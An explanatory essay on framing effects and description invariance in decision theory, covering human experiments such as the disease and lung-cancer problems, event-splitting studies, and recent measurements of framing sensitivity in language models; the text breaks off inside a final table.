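# Framing Effects and the Limits of Explaining Choice by a Hidden Objective

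## What is description invariance, and why does a hidden objective need it?

A framing effect occurs when someone chooses differently because the same options are described in different words. Psychologists have documented framing effects in people since the 1970s and 1980s, and researchers now also measure them in language models, the AI systems that read and write text. These effects conflict with decision theory's usual way of explaining behaviour, which is to suppose that the agent is maximising something.

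We often explain choices by inferring what someone values. If a neighbour drives to work by the slow coast road every morning, people conclude that she values the view more than the ten minutes she would save on a faster road. A *hidden objective* is a ranking or utility function (a numerical scale of value) that an observer attributes to an agent in this way, to explain the choices already observed and predict later ones. The standard version is an *outcome objective*, which assigns values to results regardless of how they are described.

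In *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (1988), Levin and Gaeth asked consumers to rate ground beef labeled either "75% lean" or "25% fat", which mean the same thing. Those who saw the "lean" label rated the beef more favorably, though the difference was smaller after they tasted it. Levin and Gaeth also cite an earlier finding that people judged a purchase more likely when the label gave the lean percentage.

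The *outcome* here is the packet of meat the shopper takes home, which is one quarter fat. The two labels are *descriptions* of it. A *frame* is the way someone presents a choice problem, with the options and outcomes held fixed. A framing effect is a change in choice, or in the probability of a choice, caused by a change of frame alone. *Description invariance* is the requirement that choices stay the same when someone redescribes the options in an equivalent way. Logicians and some economists call this requirement extensionality.

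### Why an outcome objective cannot follow the wording

Let p be the map that takes each description to the outcome it describes, so that p("75% lean") and p("25% fat") are the same packet of beef. Let u be the outcome objective, which gives every outcome a number. The value of a description d is then

V(d) = u(p(d)).

If two descriptions d and d′ have the same outcome, then p(d) = p(d′), so u receives the same input and V(d) = V(d′). Conversely, if V gives the same value to all descriptions of the same outcome, an observer can build a suitable u by assigning each outcome that shared value. An outcome objective therefore exists exactly when V is description-invariant, or in mathematical terms, when V factors through p.

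Getting from values to choices requires a second product to compare with the beef. Suppose a shopper chooses the beef (x) over a chicken (y) when the beef is labeled "75% lean", but chooses the chicken when the beef is labeled "25% fat". The chicken's label stays the same.

1. With the lean label the shopper strictly prefers the beef, so u(x) > u(y).
2. With the fat label the shopper strictly prefers the chicken, so u(y) > u(x).
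3. No two numbers satisfy both lines.

The contradiction arises whatever the shape of u, whether it is curved or kinked, and whether it represents selfish or altruistic preferences. If x and y are gambles, u can value each gamble as a whole by any formula. The argument doesn't require transitivity either (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), since it involves only two outcomes. A single strict reversal between two equivalent problems therefore rules out every outcome objective.

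### How the Allais pattern differs

Decision theorists had lived with anomalies before, and the most famous one does much less damage. The French economist Maurice Allais devised it in the early 1950s against expected utility, the rule that a gamble is worth the utilities of its prizes, each weighted by its probability. The statistician Leonard Savage discusses it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), the second edition of a book from 1954, and lays the four gambles out as a lottery with a hundred tickets:

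| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Under expected utility the first preference means, once the common term 0.89u($500,000) drops out of both sides, that

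0.11u($500,000) > 0.10u($2,500,000) + 0.01u($0).

Once 0.89u($0) cancels, the second preference gives the same inequality reversed, so no utility function for money fits both choices under the expectation rule. But because the four gambles are distinct, a ranking of whole gambles can put 1 above 2 and 4 above 3 without contradiction. The observer has to give up only the expectation rule.

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1986) showed both kinds of anomaly with one small set of problems. Most respondents preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. When the experimenters cut both chances to a quarter of their size, most preferred a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. This is the Allais pattern again, because shrinking both chances by the same factor cannot change an expected-utility ranking. Another problem described a two-stage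 game with a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. Otherwise, the player would get either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and had to choose between these before the first stage. Most respondents chose the $30, even though the overall chances were the same as in the previous problem, 25% for $30 and 20% for $45 (0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20).

The switch in preference between the first and second problems refutes one formula for valuing gambles, because the gambles themselves change. The second and third problems describe the same gambles differently, so no formula based only on the gambles themselves can explain the switch between them. Group majorities may not show which individuals switched, but in a medical version given to practising physicians, 56% of those who chose the riskier tumour treatment in the plain version abandoned it in the two-stage version.

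Tversky and Kahneman found that all the rival theories of risky choice of their day could accommodate the Allais paradox, but only their own prospect theory could accommodate the range of framing effects. In prospect theory, the agent first turns the problem, as worded, into gains and losses from a reference point, then assigns values. Those values apply to the problem as framed, so the theory does not supply an outcome objective.

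When Savage first considered Allais's gambles, he too preferred Gambles 1 and 4. He then looked at the lottery table, which shows that tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble one picks within a pair, and that the two pairs are identical on the remaining tickets. He switched to Gamble 3 and held that he had corrected an error. The correction assumes description invariance, because the table only redescribes Gambles 3 and 4, and Savage trusted his reaction to the new description over his reaction to the old one. Tversky and Kahneman trace their concept of framing to Savage's account of this change and to a similar passage by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa.

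### Indifference, and a coin taped to the chicken

The argument against outcome objectives has one gap. It requires strict preferences, but a choice alone does not show whether a preference is strict. If the shopper values beef and chicken exactly equally, either purchase maximises u, and the label can break the tie. A defender of outcome objectives could explain any framing effect this way.

Savage tests for indifference by adding a small bonus to one of two options; someone who is indifferent will then take the option with the bonus. Suppose the shopper, who takes the beef (x) over the chicken (y) under the lean label, is offered the same choice with a coin taped to the chicken (y⁺). She likes money, so u(y⁺) > u(y). If she still takes the beef, then u(x) ≥ u(y⁺) > u(y), so she strictly prefers the beef. If she then takes the chicken without the coin under the fat label, u(y) ≥ u(x), which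 contradicts u(x) > u(y). Adding a bonus in one frame is therefore enough to rule out indifference as the explanation for her reversal.

Savage was not wholly satisfied with the test. He wrote that it somewhat begs the question, since the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus. Here the tester needs to know only that the shopper prefers chicken with a coin to chicken without one. The coin's size matters because a large bonus could outweigh a real preference, and the test would then reveal nothing. The coin should also leave the rest of the presentation unchanged, or it becomes a new frame. Savage still much preferred this test to asking people whether they felt indifferent, because he wanted decisions, at least in principle, to settle questions of preference.

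### An assumption nobody wrote down

The classic axiom systems of decision theory do not explicitly include description invariance, even though much depends on it. In *Framing*, a review of the field, Grüne-Yanoff (2016) finds no explicit axiom that the standard framing cases would violate in the systems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, Anscombe and Aumann, or Jeffrey. Theorists wrote the principle down only after experimenters had shown people violating it. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who stated it in 1982, called it "so elementary that we hardly notice it".

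The classic systems could omit the axiom because their objects of choice have no wording. In Savage's example, five good eggs are in a bowl for an omelette, and a sixth, possibly rotten, is still in its shell. Breaking it into the bowl leads to a six-egg omelette if the egg is good, and to no omelette and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. Savage defines the act as this list of outcomes, a function that attaches a consequence to each state of the world. He saw no point in distinguishing two acts that had the same consequences in every state. Preferences range over these functions, as Gaifman and Liu (2018) explain in their summary of the system in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*. Someone who prefers an act under one description to the same act under another has not broken any of the postulates, because Savage's notation has no way to record that preference.

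The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, developed in the 1960s, has a different starting point but leads to the same result. It treats acts, states and outcomes as propositions, and on the usual reading a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "The glass is half full" and "the glass is half empty" are true in the same worlds, so they express the same proposition and have the same value. Bourgeois-Gironde and Giraud chose this model for their analysis in *Accounting for Framing-Effects* largely because its preferences are over propositions, and Grüne-Yanoff credits them with a later formal proof that extensionality is one of the model's implicit axioms.

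This makes framing effects harder to accommodate than earlier anomalies. Theorists responded to Allais by weakening the axiom he had attacked, which Tversky and Kahneman call cancellation. Under cancellation, a state of the world in which both options give the same result should not affect the choice. Other theorists gave up transitivity. With framing there is no axiom to weaken, so a theorist who wants to allow for it has to change what the preferences are about.

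Tversky and Kahneman did not think a theory of rational choice should allow choices to depend on how the options are described. They ranked the assumptions behind expected utility by their appeal as norms, with cancellation at the bottom, then transitivity, then dominance (take the option that is at least as good in every state and better in at least one), and invariance at the top, as the one assumption that everybody accepts. They judged that rational choice requires invariance but that people's actual choices violate it, so no single theory can both prescribe good choices and describe actual ones. Their earlier article, *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), reports that people are puzzled when they see their own conflicting answers. Even after rereading the problems, they want to keep both answers and also be consistent.

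People would satisfy invariance if they translated every problem into one standard form before valuing anything. In the notation above, they would work out p(d) first and then apply u. Vision does something similar when a white circle seen at a slant in dim light still looks round and white. Business schools teach students to do a version of this with money by thinking in total assets and ignoring gains and losses, but Kahneman and Tversky thought this advice was easier to give than to follow.

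The normative half of Kahneman and Tversky's verdict is more disputable. They require people to make the same choice in two versions of a problem if they recognise the versions as equivalent when they see them together. Grüne-Yanoff asks whether the experimenter or the person choosing must recognise the equivalence, and thinks it plausible that some framing effects are rational. This dispute bears on whether p maps both descriptions to the same outcome. If it does, a reversal rules out an objective defined over outcomes, whether or not the reversal is rational.

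A related condition, procedure invariance, requires that a preference stay the same however an observer asks for it. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people who choose one of two bets will often put a higher price on the other, even though the bets and their wording are the same in both tasks. Some writers call this procedural framing, but an agent could satisfy either condition and violate the other.

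An observer who sees a strict reversal can keep a hidden objective only by denying some step of the argument. One option is to deny that each choice reveals the values behind it, by supposing that the agent maximises a fixed utility plus a random error and that some reversals are mistakes. Another is to deny that p sends both descriptions to the same outcome, perhaps because the label gives the shopper information about the meat, and to distinguish outcomes more finely. The observer can also accept a partial objective, which ranks only those pairs of options whose choice does not depend on the frame and leaves beef and chicken unranked. Finally, the observer can drop p and assign values to descriptions instead, so that "75% lean" is worth more than "25% fat".

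## How much do people's choices change with the description?

One strict reversal rules out an outcome objective for the person who makes it. To estimate how many people make such reversals, experimenters have mostly shown each participant a single wording, compared the groups, and inferred how individuals would have chosen under the other wording.

The best-known experiment is the disease problem. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the US is preparing for an unusual disease that will probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read the outcomes worded as gains, and another of 155 read them worded as losses.

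| | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain wording | "200 people will be saved" | 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 that nobody will | 72% |
| Loss wording | "400 people will die" | 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that all 600 will | 22% |

With 600 lives at risk, saving 200 means losing 400, so both rows describe the same two programmes, provided readers take "200" to mean exactly 200 and not at least 200. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in several other groups, including university faculty and physicians.

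Their explanation is that prospect theory's value function v flattens as gains or losses grow. Under the gain wording, v(200) is more than a third of v(600), so the sure rescue beats the gamble. Under the loss wording, 400 certain deaths are worse than a two-thirds chance of 600. The curve needs only a slight bend. If value grows as the number of lives to the power 0.88, the median exponent that the two psychologists estimated in 1992, the sure option is worth 14% more than the gamble under the gain wording and is 5% worse under the loss wording. (These figures leave out the theory's adjustment of probabilities, which pushes in the same direction.)

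Medical decisions show a similar shift. McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery is more dangerous at first but gives better odds after five years:

| Out of 100 patients | Survival frame: surgery | Survival frame: radiation | Mortality frame: surgery | Mortality frame: radiation |
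|---|---|---|---|---|
| During or just after treatment | 90 live | 100 live | 10 die | 0 die |
| By the end of year one | 68 alive | 77 alive | 32 dead | 23 dead |
| By the end of year five | 34 alive | 22 alive | 66 dead | 78 dead |

Of the 247 people who read the survival frame, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read the mortality frame. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems like a bigger improvement than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians or statistically trained business students than among the patients.

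The effect also occurs in choices about money. Tversky and Kahneman told one group to assume they were $300 richer and offered them a choice between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing; 72% took the sure gain. They told another group to assume they were $500 richer and offered them a choice between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing; 36% took the sure loss. Both groups were choosing between being $400 richer for certain and an even chance of being $300 or $500 richer.

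### From groups to individuals

None of these results shows a particular person reversing. But suppose that everyone has a fixed choice under each wording of the disease problem, even though they see only one. There are then four types of people:

| Type | Under gain wording | Under loss wording | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sure | sure option | sure option | a |
| Always gamble | gamble | gamble | b |
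| Usual switcher | sure option | gamble | c |
| Opposite switcher | gamble | sure option | d |

Suppose also that the two groups contain the same mix of types, which random assignment would ensure on average. The people who take the sure option under the gain wording are the "always sure" type and the usual switchers. Under the loss wording, they are the "always sure" type and the opposite switchers. So

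a + c = 0.72

a + d = 0.22.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives c − d = 0.50. The total share of switchers is therefore

c + d = 0.50 + 2d,

which is at least 0.50, because d can't be negative. At least half of the people would choose differently under the other wording. At most half are *consistent choosers*, who would choose the same option in every frame studied.

The true share of switchers could be much higher. Since a + d = 0.22, d can be as large as 0.22, which would make 94% of people switchers. The share depends on how closely each person's choice in one frame tracks their choice in the other. *Divergence and Convergence of Risky Decision Making Across Prospective Gains and Losses* reports experiments in which people's choices about gains did not predict their choices about losses. If choices in the two frames were also independent in the disease problem, c would be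 0.72 × 0.78 = 0.56 and d would be 0.28 × 0.22 = 0.06, making 62% of people switchers.

The gap between the groups gives a lower bound on the share of people who would switch, so sampling error in the gap carries over to the bound. With about 150 people in each group, a 95% confidence interval for a 50-point gap runs from roughly 40 to 60 points, so the cautious claim is that at least 40% of people would switch.

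The same subtraction gives a minimum of 26% switchers for the lung-cancer problem and 36% for the money problem. In the lung-cancer problem, most people chose surgery in both frames, 82% in one and 56% in the other, so comparing only the majority choices would miss the effect of the wording. Even with a gap of zero, many people could be switching, as long as equal numbers switch in each direction.

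The bound also assumes that each person's choice under each wording is fixed. Everyone might instead be undecided, taking the sure option with probability 0.72 under one wording and 0.22 under the other. Then nobody belongs to a type, and the bound no longer measures how many people have two settled, conflicting preferences. There is still a framing effect, because the wording changes everyone's probabilities.

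### Later replications

The original disease experiment gave an unusually large gap. In the Many Labs project of 2014, many laboratories ran the same disease problem and pooled all their results, so failures to find the effect could not go unreported. Researchers often express framing effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The pooled result was d = 0.60, roughly what one would see if 64% chose the sure option in one frame and 36% in the other.

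Im and Chen (2022) analysed answers to the problem from more than 100,000 people in 49 countries, collected in a global survey about COVID-19. They measured the effect with Cohen's h, a similar scale designed for comparing two proportions, and got 0.61. The original 72% and 22% give 1.05 on that scale. The effect is real, but the minimum share of people who would switch is usually closer to three in ten than to a half.

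Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis covered more than 200 measured effects and about 30,000 participants across many kinds of framing task, and its average effect was d = 0.31. Steiger and Kühberger repeated and extended it in 2018, this time correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and got 0.52. Such a correction normally shrinks an estimate, so selective publication is a poor explanation for this literature. In a 1999 analysis restricted to tasks like the disease problem, Kühberger and colleagues found that 63% of people chose a sure gain and 41% a sure loss, a gap of 22 points.

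The effect persists when the problem involves something other than 600 lives and a one-third chance. DeKay and colleagues (2022) varied almost everything about the problem at once. They replaced human lives with money, animals or crops, multiplied the stakes by factors from 0.1 to 10, used 13 different probabilities, and wrote the probabilities as fractions, percentages or words. The gap averaged about 26 points and held up across nearly all the variations. Researchers also haven't found a kind of person who is reliably immune. Measures of thinking style show no consistent relation to the effect, and skill with numbers makes little difference.

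Some designs give small effects. Steiger and Kühberger's estimates ranged from d = 0.16 to d = 0.91 depending on how the experimenters set up the task. When Kühberger and colleagues paid people real money in 2002, they found the usual pattern with larger payoffs, but with small ones people gambled regardless of the wording. Health campaigns that stress the benefits of acting differ in persuasiveness from those that stress the harms of not acting by only about d = 0.10. This difference is weak evidence about description invariance, since the benefits of a screening test and the harms of skipping it need not be the same facts in different words. In food studies, positive wording improved people's attitudes substantially (d = 0.82) but barely changed their intentions (d = 0.05).

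### Which part of the outcome the wording mentions

The loss wording of the disease problem changes the verb from "saved" to "die". It also changes which people the sure option mentions, from the 200 who survive to the 400 who don't. The gamble mentions both possible results in either wording. An experimenter can separate the two changes by describing the sure option as "400 people will not be saved", which keeps the verb of the gain wording but mentions the people who die.

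In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) systematically varied how the two options were described. Within each frame, the sure option and the gamble could each be described by only the good part of the outcome, only the bad part, or both, which gives nine descriptions of the problem per frame. Pairing each gain description with each loss description yields 81 versions of the framing experiment, including the classic disease problem. They tested these versions on an online sample of 906 people and a student sample of 521.

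The classic pairing is *mismatched*, because the description of the sure option gives its good part in one frame and its bad part in the other. A *matched* pairing mentions the same parts in both frames. Dou and DeKay (2019) point out in *Is the Risky-Choice Framing Effect an Artifact of Mismatched Options?* that stating both parts of the sure option ("200 saved and 400 not saved", with the equivalent in the loss frame) can eliminate the effect, and that other mismatched pairings can amplify or reverse it.

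One explanation is fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, which holds that people reduce the numbers to a rough gist. Under the classic gain wording, they compare "some people are saved" with "some are saved or none are", and the sure option looks better. Removing the words about nobody being saved leaves "some are saved" against "some are saved", which gives no reason to prefer the sure option. Removing the words about 600 being saved instead leaves "some" against "none", a starker contrast than the original. Reversing the effect requires the opposite emphasis. For example, the sure option could mention only the 400 not saved in the gain frame and only the 200 who will not die in the loss frame. A rival theory, the explicated valence account, predicts a similar pattern from how good or bad the stated parts of each option sound.

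Prospect theory doesn't predict that choices will change when a description states or omits part of an option's outcome. Once the word "saved" has set the reference point, the sure option is a gain of 200 whether or not the text adds that 400 others are not saved. *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021) explains that mentioning the gamble's chance of saving nobody should also make no difference, because v(0) = 0. Yet these edits changed people's choices substantially. DeKay and Dou conclude that versions of fuzzy-trace theory and the valence account, but not prospect theory, can fit the pattern.

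Incomplete descriptions account for part of the famous effect, but not all of it. A considerable framing effect remained when DeKay and Dou averaged over their balanced set of descriptions, and it persisted when the descriptions matched. DeKay then repeated the experiment with 1,697 people, a sample that closely resembled the US population, in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (2026). This time 477 of them, many more than in the earlier study, chose between options that spelled out both the good and the bad parts of the outcome, and all the earlier effects reappeared. Changing the verb therefore still shifts choices when everyone has the full numbers.

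### One branch or two

Words like "saved" and "die" have associations, and someone who explains choices by an objective over outcomes can always ask whether the words also convey information. This objection is much weaker when the new description only rearranges numbers.

Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions to make together. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss. That combination gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman offered these two combined gambles directly to another 86 people,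 all 86 chose the better one.

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum found a still simpler redescription. A *branch* of a gamble is a prize together with its probability, as the gamble displays them. If two branches have the same prize, anyone can merge them by adding their probabilities: a 5% chance of $96 and an 85% chance of $96 make a 90% chance of $96. Birnbaum (2004), in *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory*, offered people this pair of gambles in both forms:

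| | Gamble I | Gamble J |
|---|---|---|
| Merged form | 5%: $12 | 10%: $12 |
| | 5%: $14 | 5%: $90 |
| | 90%: $96 | 85%: $96 |
| Split form | 5%: $12 | 5%: $12 |
| | 5%: $14 | 5%: $12 |
| | 5%: $96 | 5%: $90 |
| | 85%: $96 | 85%: $96 |

In the split form, a reader can compare the gambles line by line and see that gamble I is never worse than gamble J and is better on two lines. The merged form describes the same gambles but hides this advantage. For any sum of money, gamble I offers at least as good a chance as gamble J of winning that much or more, and for some sums it offers a better chance. Decision theorists say that gamble I *stochastically dominates* gamble J.

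Birnbaum built the pair from a single gamble, a 10% chance of $12 and a 90% chance of $96. To make J, he split the $96 branch and cut the smaller piece to $90. To make I, he split the $12 branch and raised one piece to $14. So J is slightly worse than the original gamble and I is slightly better, but J has two large prizes and one small one, while I has two small prizes and one large one.

Birnbaum ran four studies with 3,440 people, some of whom played a chosen gamble for real money. Averaged over two such pairs, people chose the dominated gamble 64.3% of the time in the merged form and 12.2% of the time in the split form. The same people saw both forms among their 20 choices, so Birnbaum could observe switching directly instead of inferring it from differences between groups. In all 28 comparisons, significantly more people chose the dominated gamble only in the merged form than only in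 the split form.

Changing how the gambles were displayed did little to stop people from choosing the dominated one. Birnbaum tried pie charts, numbers of tickets, and lists of every ticket's prize. He also stated the chance of winning each amount "or more", which is the comparison that defines stochastic dominance, but 80% of people still chose the dominated gamble in one pair and 86% in the other.

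He also settled an older question about coloured marbles. In 1986 Tversky and Kahneman had offered lotteries in which the colour of a marble fixed the prize. All 88 people who saw the fully split version chose the better lottery. After the experimenters merged colours with equal prizes, 58% of another 124 people chose the worse one. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people were comparing the lotteries colour by colour, and that the merged version misled them because the worse lottery paid more on green. Birnbaum varied the colours and the splitting separately:

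| Choices of the dominated gamble | Merged | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Same colours in both gambles | 74.6% | 14.6% |
| Different colours | 74.1% | 16.6% |

The colours hardly mattered, and the splitting accounted for nearly all of the change.

Event splitting is a harder problem for most theories of risky choice than the disease problem. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster (2015) class such choices as framing effects and note that neither expected utility nor cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 revision of prospect theory, can account for them. Under cumulative prospect theory, the weights of two branches with the same prize add up to the weight of the merged branch, so splitting a branch doesn't change a gamble's value. With standard parameters, the theory gives I a value of 42.2 and J a value of 41.9 in both forms. Birnbaum's model gives the pieces of a split branch more total weight than the merged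 branch. It values J above I in the merged form (63.1 to 45.8) and I above J in the split form (53.1 to 51.4). Birnbaum published the prediction that people would choose J before anyone tested it. The model succeeds because the values it assigns depend on how the gamble's description lists the branches.

Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025) disagreed about whether people can learn to recognize the dominated gamble in the merged form, so they tested it together in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*. They used the same gambles with prizes in pounds. Before any training, 68% of one randomly assigned group chose the dominated gamble in the merged form, against 18% of another group in the split form. They then had people flip an animated display back and forth between the two forms at least six times, comparing the gambles ticket by ticket.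 Choices of the dominated gamble fell by only 11 percentage points, the net result of 166 of the 687 people switching to the better gamble after the training and 92 switching to the worse one.

The second experiment also tested whether people were indifferent between the gambles, which would leave an outcome objective intact. The 401 participants could answer "I am indifferent", but before training only 17 did, and most still preferred the dominated gamble. Most of those who preferred it also judged it more likely to give the better outcome. They had misread the odds, and people made this mistake far less often when the branches were already split for them.

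## How much do language models' choices change with the wording?

Someone who has answered the disease problem once may remember it, so experimenters often give each wording to a different group of people and infer from the two groups' answers whether people would switch. A language model can start every trial from a blank conversation, so an experimenter can give it the same problem hundreds of times in each wording and estimate how likely it is to make each choice. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz found a framing effect in GPT-3 this way in 2023, though both the models and the tests have changed a great deal since then.

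### Six models and the disease problem

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) collected 11,519 choices from six models for *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*. Their four scenarios put 600 people, $600,000, 600 pieces of equipment or 600 hectares of forest at risk. Each scenario offers a safe option that saves a third for certain and a gamble that saves everything or nothing. The gamble's chance of success is one in three in two of the scenarios and somewhere between 10% and 50% in the other two.

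In the original set, each topic was worded only as a gain or only as a loss, so a difference between responses to gains and losses could have come from the topics rather than the wording. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore added a mirrored version of each scenario. For example, "200 people are saved for certain" became "400 people will die for certain".

When the models answered from the scenario alone, they chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under loss wording. Four of the six gaps exceed the 50 points that Tversky and Kahneman found in students, and the smallest is about the size of the gap in later replications with people. In other runs, a model could first open up to two, three or four of seven information cards. The cards covered matters such as cost, timing and the worst case, with a line about each option. The table gives the percentage of safe choices for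 three of the models:

| Model | No cards: gain | No cards: loss | Two cards: gain | Two cards: loss | Four cards: gain | Four cards: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 38 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84 | 5 | 99 | 55 | 99 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83 | 23 | 96 | 60 | 100 | 34 |

These figures are averages over four topics, so GPT-4.1's 38% could combine topics where it nearly always took the safe option with others where it nearly always gambled.

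In every model, the gap was smaller with two cards than with none. With four cards, it almost disappeared for GPT-4.1 but was slightly larger than with no cards for GPT-4o-mini. Chandramouli and Gernand had decided in advance that a gap of less than 10 points would matter little. They could show that the gap was that small in only 2 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit.

Even where the gap shrank, the models may have been as sensitive to wording as before. Most of the cards count against the gamble, and the models opened the worst-case card in at least 90% of runs with three or four cards. They were already choosing the safe option nearly every time under gain wording, so an extra reason to avoid the gamble could only change their choices under loss wording, which would shrink the gap. The prompt format also changed between the runs with no cards and those with two.

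For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak described by its 400 deaths. In that scenario, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of runs with cards and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96% in every other scenario. The models may have seen the disease problem in training, or they may be affected by any mention of deaths. The mismatch between the 200 saved and the 400 dead may also contribute, as it does in people.

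The exact sentences mattered too. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario that kept its numbers and its gain or loss wording. Without cards, the size of the framing gap varied across versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A framing effect measured with one pair of sentences is therefore a poor estimate of how sensitive a model is to framing in general.

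All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and all of them answered with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning first.

### Models that reason before they answer

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the choices of 20 language models with those of 360 people. Some of the models were conversational, and others were reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each question offered a choice between two gambles, such as an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain 3,500. Ge and colleagues used three such pairs and varied the order of the options, whether the amounts were gains or losses, and what explanation they asked for. They repeated each question ten times.

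The choices of the three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 or more with those of a pure maximiser of expected payoff. The correlations were below 0.5 for the conversational models and 0.14 for people. Changing the order of the options or switching between gains and losses strongly affected the conversational models' choices but hardly affected those of the reasoning models.

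To measure consistency across orders, Ge and colleagues calculated the share of answers favouring a given gamble in each order. They averaged the difference between the two shares over all questions and subtracted that average from 1. A score of 1 means that order never mattered. This directly tests description invariance, since swapping two gambles on the page changes neither of them.

Their measure for gains and losses works differently. If p is the probability of choosing a given gamble, then

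frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|.

The "loss" version here turns a chance of winning 5,000 into a chance of losing 5,000, which changes the outcome rather than just its description. An agent gets a perfect score if its choice flips between the two versions. Someone who maximises expected payoff will flip, because an expected gain of 4,000 beats a certain 3,500, while a certain loss of 3,500 beats an expected loss of 4,000. A cautious person who takes the sure amount both times scores zero, even though one fixed utility function for money can explain both choices. Someone who tosses a coin every time scores 1. The score measures how closely an agent follows expected payoffs, so the evidence that reasoning models satisfy description invariance comes from varying the order of the options.

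By the same measure, people were much less sensitive to gains and losses than conversational models. But Ge and colleagues pooled all 360 people into a single choice rate, so switches in opposite directions cancel out.

Ge and colleagues attribute the split between conversational and reasoning models to mathematical training, based on comparisons of paired, openly available models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaves like a conversational model, while its mathematical version behaves like a reasoning model. The ordinary and "thinking" versions of Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B differ in the same way. For the Olmo models, the researchers could also test checkpoints saved during training. The difference was already present after the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and later stages had no systematic effect.

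Comparing these pairs doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the thinking versions also write out their calculations when they answer. Ge and colleagues asked the conversational models for a mathematical explanation, which often made their choices less rational than asking for a one-sentence explanation did. But the prompt asked for a letter plus an explanation, so a model could give its letter before calculating anything.

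Calculation is a plausible reason for the stability. A model that works out expected payoffs reduces both gambles to numbers before comparing them, and the numbers are the same whichever gamble comes first. Kahneman and Tversky thought this kind of standard form would make people's choices invariant, but it requires a problem that can be solved with a formula.

### Advice without a formula

Most requests for advice don't include payoffs that can be multiplied by their probabilities. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) created 240 scenarios about health, finance, careers and legal rights, in which someone is considering a step such as a treatment or an investment. One version of each scenario gives the chance of success, for example 80%, and another gives the chance of not succeeding, in this case 20%. The rest of the prompt stays the same. Seven models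 answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

The answer changed between the success and failure wordings in 32.4% of 6,644 matched cases. The rate ranged from 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63% for GPT-4o-mini, and was 36.8% in a follow-up with three models on 32 of the scenarios. The answer switched between yes and no in only 42 cases. All the other changes were to or from "uncertain", most often from "uncertain" under the success wording to "no" under the failure wording. The wording therefore mostly affected whether a model gave a definite answer, which is weaker evidence against an outcome objective than a reversal between two actions would be.

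Chance variation explains little of this. In the follow-up, Zhang and colleagues also rewrote the prompts in a conversational style and ran each one three times. Repeated runs of the same prompt produced different choices in 7% of comparisons, while runs with opposite wordings did so in 34%.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, each changed their advice in about 33% of the main cases. Yet Ge and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, among other models, made choices between gambles that were nearly independent of order. The two results are compatible if reasoning protects a model mainly when a calculation settles the answer. The advice scenarios give the probability but no figures for what success and failure are worth, so the model has to weigh them itself. The protection may also depend on the style of the prompt, since Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its advice in only 14% of cases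 with the conversational prompts.

### A vote and an injured deer

The more of a problem an experimenter rewrites, the harder it is to be sure that the two versions are equivalent. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models a life-or-death vote between options A and B, with 20 trials of each version per model. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with one version and 68.8% with the other. Wang and Zhang describe the versions as logically equivalent, but the two prompts give different information:

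| | Version with 4.3% for B | Version with 68.8% for B |
|---|---|---|
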